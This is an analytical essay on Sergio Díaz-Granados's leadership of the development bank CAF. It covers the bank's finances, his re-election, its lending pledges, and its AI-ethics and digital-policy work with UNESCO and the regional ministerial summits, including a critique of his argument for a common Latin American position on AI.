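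Venezuela owed CAF $1.95 billion in principal at the end of 2025, of which $541 million was overdue, plus $229 million in uncollected interest and fees. CAF says it expects to recover everything, noting that Venezuela is a founding member and has repeatedly said it intends to pay. CAF has set aside only $67 million against losses, about 3 percent of the principal. Fitch expects the loans to remain unpaid through 2028. CAF could still recover the money later, but the provision would cover only a small loss. Losing all the principal would cost CAF 11 percent of its equity, a serious loss but one the bank could survive.

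### A second term

The board re-elected Díaz-Granados on 15 December 2025. MercoPress' *Díaz-Granados reelected for second term at helm of CAF* (2025) gives the date as 16 December, but CAF's own statements give the 15th. CAF (2025) announced that he had the full support of the shareholder countries, but it published no vote count and mentioned no rival. By then, most of the new full members had seats on the board, which was chaired by Trinidad and Tobago's finance minister, Davendranath Tancoo, according to CAF. The second term began on 1 September 2026, five years after the first.

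CAF cited the capital increase, the new members, the credit ratings and stronger engagement with the private sector as reasons for re-electing Díaz-Granados. The accounts support the first three much better than the last. *TIME* had also included him in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people.

After the vote, Díaz-Granados said he aimed to double the portfolio by 2031. This goal is much more ambitious than the doubling promised in 2021, because it starts from a larger base and allows less time. It would take the portfolio to about $77 billion and require growth of 12 percent a year. At the 8 percent that Fitch expects, the portfolio would reach $61 billion.

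Díaz-Granados's largest announcement for a single country in 2026 was for Colombia. In July, two weeks before a new government took office in Bogotá, he confirmed $9 billion for energy and transport projects there in 2026–2030, according to Quiceno (2026), in *CAF hará la apuesta más ambiciosa por Colombia durante el periodo 2026-2030*. Colombia owed CAF $4.9 billion at the end of 2025. If the whole $9 billion were added to that debt, the country would account for about a quarter of CAF's portfolio in 2030, even if the portfolio grew by 8 percent a year. CAF limits its exposure to any one government to 20 percent and in practice has kept it to 15. Much of the money will therefore have to replace loans that Colombia repays, or go to borrowers other than the national government. Energy and transport are conventional choices for CAF, since infrastructure programmes, transport and utilities already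 made up 83 percent of its loans.

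## How digital policy and artificial intelligence entered his agenda

Díaz-Granados inherited CAF's work on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2019, two years before he arrived, the bank set up a State Digital Innovation Directorate to help governments use data and new technology. His predecessor, Luis Carranza, said during the pandemic that CAF was using AI and data to improve public policy and simplify administrative procedures, as reported in CAF's *América Latina debe ponerse en modo startup para acelerar la recuperación económica*. Carranza and Colombia's president, Iván Duque, also opened a conference whose first session, according to CAF's agenda, was about using data and AI to speed up the digital transformation of the state. Under Díaz-Granados the subject widened from government offices to international rules, and then to data centres and computing power.

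### From government offices to AI ethics

On 15 September 2021, two weeks into the job, he gave a speech on AI to open ExperiencIA, an online event on AI in the public sector that CAF held with Telefónica, Microsoft and a Colombian centre affiliated with the World Economic Forum. Atalayar's *Digital transformation and artificial intelligence* gives the fullest account of his words. He called AI "an opportunity for improvement and an ethical challenge" and said it required ethical principles and adequate controls. He wanted a balance between regulation and development. He said algorithms should help people make decisions but never make them alone, and that humans were not going to be replaced.

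The rule about algorithms is his most concrete known statement on how governments should use AI. Taken literally, it would forbid fully automatic decisions even on routine applications, but he did not say whether he intended this.

In its press release on the event, CAF (2021) quoted Díaz-Granados only on the bank's own work: the directorate, its aim of more efficient and transparent administration, and finance for modernisation. The release also listed three obstacles to AI in the region's public sector: weak ethical policies, missing rules for data and algorithms, and an unprepared workforce. These were conclusions of the event, where CAF presented a report on the subject, rather than statements by him.

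In 2022 CAF published another report on AI in government with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report was meant partly to help the region's governments work towards a shared vision of AI in the public sector, so CAF's publications had a regional aim well before Díaz-Granados argued for one in Santiago. CAF also signed an agreement with the payments company Mastercard that year.

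The agreement with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had the most lasting consequences. In May 2022 Díaz-Granados and UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos signed a letter of intent to put into practice the agency's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of voluntary principles that its member states had adopted in November 2021. He said that governments needed new tools to improve public management, "but we must ensure that they meet ethical criteria" (CAF, 2022). The two organisations also promised to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would provide methods, guidelines and training.

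### The council that became a working group

There is no public sign that the intergovernmental AI council was ever formed. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), a summit of Latin American and Caribbean ministers and senior officials created a working group, to be led by Chile, with a view to forming one. The ministers also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years. The governments later made the working group permanent.

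| Summit | Governments | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 signed | Working group, with a council as the eventual aim |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 signed | Commitments on AI education, ethics and governance |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | At least 15 took part | Roadmap of 11 products for the next 12 months |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 agreed | Permanent working group and a second roadmap |

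The group's first programme was the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit's *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). UNESCO and CAF were to provide technical help and money. Most of the roadmap's 11 products were studies, guides and training. They included a survey of AI rules in the region, a method for drafting new rules, workshops for political leaders, and a study of how much high-performance computing the region needs.

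The third summit was planned for 2 and 3 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), but took place almost nine months later. The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) reports that the first roadmap enabled progress on regional instruments, but does not list the products the group had finished. The second roadmap provides for a group of specialists on disinformation, a handbook for responding to it quickly, an online course, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and more studies and workshops on infrastructure. The Dominican Republic took over the working group's presidency for 2026–27, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported.

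Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, said in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that the number of countries that turn the commitments into public policy matters more to UNESCO than the number of documents. By that stricter measure, the group has few results so far, though it has outlasted several changes of government and now has a permanent mandate.

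CAF's staff did much of the public speaking in this process. At Cartagena, Rodrigo Peñailillo, CAF's head in Colombia, described the bank's work with UNESCO, a guide for governments that want to promote AI, and plans for financing AI projects (CAF, 2024). Enrique Zapata, a CAF specialist in digital transformation, called for a long-term vision that transcends politics. The idea of a common position also appeared in the bank's statements before it appeared in Díaz-Granados's. In October 2023, CAF promised to help the region act "como un bloque" (as a bloc) on AI policy, in a statement in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023).

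CAF and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held a dialogue on digital governance in Montevideo from 26 to 28 November 2025. In its credits, CAF and UNDP's *Los retos de la gobernanza digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) places CAF's part of the work "under the leadership" of Díaz-Granados. Institutions normally credit the person in charge this way, so the phrase shows that the dialogue took place while he led CAF, but it is not evidence of his views.

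### The Santiago forum

On 14 September 2026, two weeks into his second term, Díaz-Granados opened a CAF forum in Santiago, Chile, called "Digitalizar para transformar" (digitalise to transform). Ministers or senior officials from Chile, Paraguay, the Dominican Republic and Brazil attended, as did legislators and companies including the chip designer NVIDIA and the online retailer Mercado Libre. Brazil's digital government secretary, Rogério Souza Mascarenhas, gave the opening lecture on digital sovereignty, broadly a country's control over the technology and data it depends on.

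CAF announced there that over the next five years it would double its finance for projects with significant digital components, to more than $12 billion. News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026), which carries the bank's account of the forum, describes three areas of work up to 2031:

- helping public bodies to use AI safely, responsibly and effectively;
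- financing connectivity, data centres, processing infrastructure and cybersecurity;
- helping firms, especially micro, small and medium-sized ones, to adopt AI in ways that bring innovation and good jobs.

The bank also said it would seek more money from financial partners and the private sector. The pledge and the three areas are in CAF's words, while Díaz-Granados himself argued for a common regional position. He also stressed that the region should develop its own solutions and not just consume technology, according to Diario Libre's *CAF destinará 12,000 millones de dólares a la transformación digital en Latinoamérica* (2026). Colombia's technology minister had said much the same at Cartagena two years earlier.

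CAF's 2026 forum in Panama included a closed-door panel on technology and competitiveness. At the panel, Paraguay's deputy technology minister presented plans to reduce bureaucracy with AI, according to The Asunción Times' *Reduced Bureaucracy, Faster Services*. CAF plans to continue the discussion at its January 2027 forum in Panama, where AI and the region's digital future will be among the main subjects.

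### Is $12 billion really double?

If $12 billion is double the earlier amount, CAF provided about $6 billion in the previous five years, though the announcement does not give that figure. An earlier, undated CAF infographic, *Conectividad, inclusión y transformación digital para un mayor progreso*, put the bank's digital finance much lower, at $2.785 billion over six years.

| | Infographic | Base implied by "double" | 2026 pledge |
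|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2.785 billion | About $6 billion | Over $12 billion |
| Period | Six years, not named | Five years to 2026 | Five years to 2031 |
| Average per year | $0.46 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| What counts | Operations for connectivity, inclusion and digital transformation | Presumably the same as the pledge | Projects with "significant" digital components |

Measured against the infographic, the pledge is a fivefold increase in yearly finance. The implied base is itself 2.6 times the infographic's yearly average.

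Differences in the periods covered could explain part of the gap. The infographic lists $447 million for El Salvador, which became a CAF shareholder only after 2021, so the six years it covers probably run into Díaz-Granados's first term and overlap with the five years before the pledge. If digital lending grew quickly during his term, the later years would raise the average. A few big loans also make a large difference. Almost all of Panama's $350 million, for example, came from one credit operation.

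The definition probably matters more. A loan to build schools might include internet connections and computers, and CAF could count only those or the entire loan. The announcement does not specify which, or how large a component must be to count as significant. It also mentions no tracking method like the one CAF uses for green finance. A loan for a smart electricity grid, for example, could count towards both the digital and the green pledge.

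CAF's claim that it is doubling digital finance may well be true under its current definition, but outsiders cannot check it without a list of the operations behind the $6 billion. The amount looks feasible, since digital projects at $2.4 billion a year would make up 13 percent of approvals at their 2025 level.

CAF will find it harder to change what the money pays for. The infographic classifies 33 credit operations as digitalisation of the state, 13 as connectivity and inclusion, and only 8 as digitalisation of firms. There are only 41 operations in total, so some fall under more than one heading. CAF has therefore done least in the third area of the Santiago plan, AI in small firms, in line with its weak record on private lending.

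Data centres would be a newer kind of project for the bank. In August 2026 CAF was considering financing some in Argentina, according to *La CAF analiza financiar data centers en la Argentina* (Maza, 2026). Pablo Bello, CAF's manager for digital transformation, said the country had the infrastructure, talent and energy to benefit from AI. This, too, was a staff member's assessment, not a statement by Díaz-Granados.

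### The argument for a common position

In Santiago, Díaz-Granados argued in three steps:

1. No country in Latin America and the Caribbean can influence the rules for AI on its own.
2. A coordinated region can share capacity, turn local solutions into regional goods and negotiate from a stronger position.
3. Decisions on data governance, access to compute, standards, employment and "seguridad" must therefore not be made without the region.

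Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. "Seguridad" can mean safety (preventing harmful accidents) or security (protection from attackers), and he did not say which he meant. CAF's plan covers both to some extent, since it includes cybersecurity and the safe use of AI by governments.

The first step of the argument is right about international rules but less so about national ones. Any country can regulate how its own hospitals, police and banks use AI, and Brazil's market is large enough for foreign companies to take its laws seriously. But the most advanced AI systems and the chips they run on come mostly from outside the region, and no government in the region can decide alone how others build or sell them. The 2023 Santiago summit had made a related complaint, that developing countries were absent from or poorly represented in the forums where governments coordinate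 on technology.

The second step combines two claims that need different evidence. Sharing capacity requires little political agreement. A small country that could not keep a supercomputer busy can pay for part of one, and a government can reuse software that its neighbour has already tested. Bargaining as a group is harder because members must keep to a common position even when one of them receives a better offer. Countries that want data centres have good reason to compete for them with cheap energy or lighter rules, which would weaken any common demand on the companies that build them.

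The third step also depends on a premise he left out, that the governments and companies making these decisions would have some reason to listen to the region. In the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, 33 countries voting together have some influence, but they have much less over who gets scarce chips. They could offer a large market and, as an official of the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) has pointed out, cheap and clean energy for data centres.

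Countries' unequal readiness for AI is one obstacle to a common position. The Latin American AI Index, which Chile's national AI centre produces, compares countries on infrastructure and skills, research, and governance. CAF was among the backers of the first edition, according to CEPAL (2023). The 2025 edition put Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in the leading group, well ahead of many of their neighbours. A country still extending internet access has less use for a joint position on training large AI models.

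Inequality also strengthens the case for sharing, since the countries with the least capacity gain most from using another country's. But the leading countries have to be willing to share, and CAF's money gives it little influence over them. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay accounted for about $59 million, or 2 percent, of the digital finance in CAF's infographic. There may also be little computing power to share. The 2024 roadmap, citing the index's first edition, noted poor results across the region in cloud computing and a scarcity of computing centres. The 2023 summit endorsed sharing computing infrastructure, but the 2026 roadmap still offers mainly studies and workshops on it.

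The record of coordination is also mixed. *Declaración de Santiago*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, does not list Argentina among the countries that took part in the 2024 Montevideo summit. On 3 November 2026, seven weeks after Díaz-Granados's speech, ministers from Latin America, Spain and Portugal met in Madrid and launched an Ibero-American alliance on AI. They also adopted a declaration with thirteen priorities, committing to ethical AI, technological sovereignty and the protection of the region's languages and cultures, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement. Paraguay's technology minister had attended the Santiago forum,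 so taking part in CAF's meetings does not commit a government to a common position.

A month later, on 2 December, governments meeting in São Paulo adopted ECLAC's regional digital and AI agenda, which has 36 objectives. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) quoted ECLAC official Marco Llinás as saying that Latin America should speak "con una sola voz" (with one voice) on AI despite ideological differences. His advice resembles Díaz-Granados's, but by then the region had at least three overlapping forums where governments could follow it: the ethics summits, the Ibero-American alliance and ECLAC's agenda. Each takes time from the same few officials, which is a particular problem for small countries because they have the fewest to send.

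The best reply to these objections is that regional cooperation does not need every country. The other governments went ahead in Madrid without Argentina and Paraguay, and the ethics summits have continued with changing membership. Llinás made a similar point about industry, saying that the region need not take part in every link of the AI supply chain and should concentrate on those where it has an advantage, such as farming applications. Unlike a summit, CAF can lend to whichever members want a shared computing centre or a common data system. It can finance data centres in Argentina even while Argentina stays out of the declarations.

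This reply works well for shared capacity, which depends on CAF's ordinary business of financing infrastructure. It is weaker for bargaining, which depends on governments giving up a better deal of their own. Each country that stays out reduces the market the others can offer and gives companies somewhere else to go. Díaz-Granados's argument also suits CAF, his employer, as does his case for closer ties with Europe.

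In his published remarks from the 2021 event, the UNESCO signing and the Santiago forum, Díaz-Granados does not mention risks specific to the most advanced AI models.
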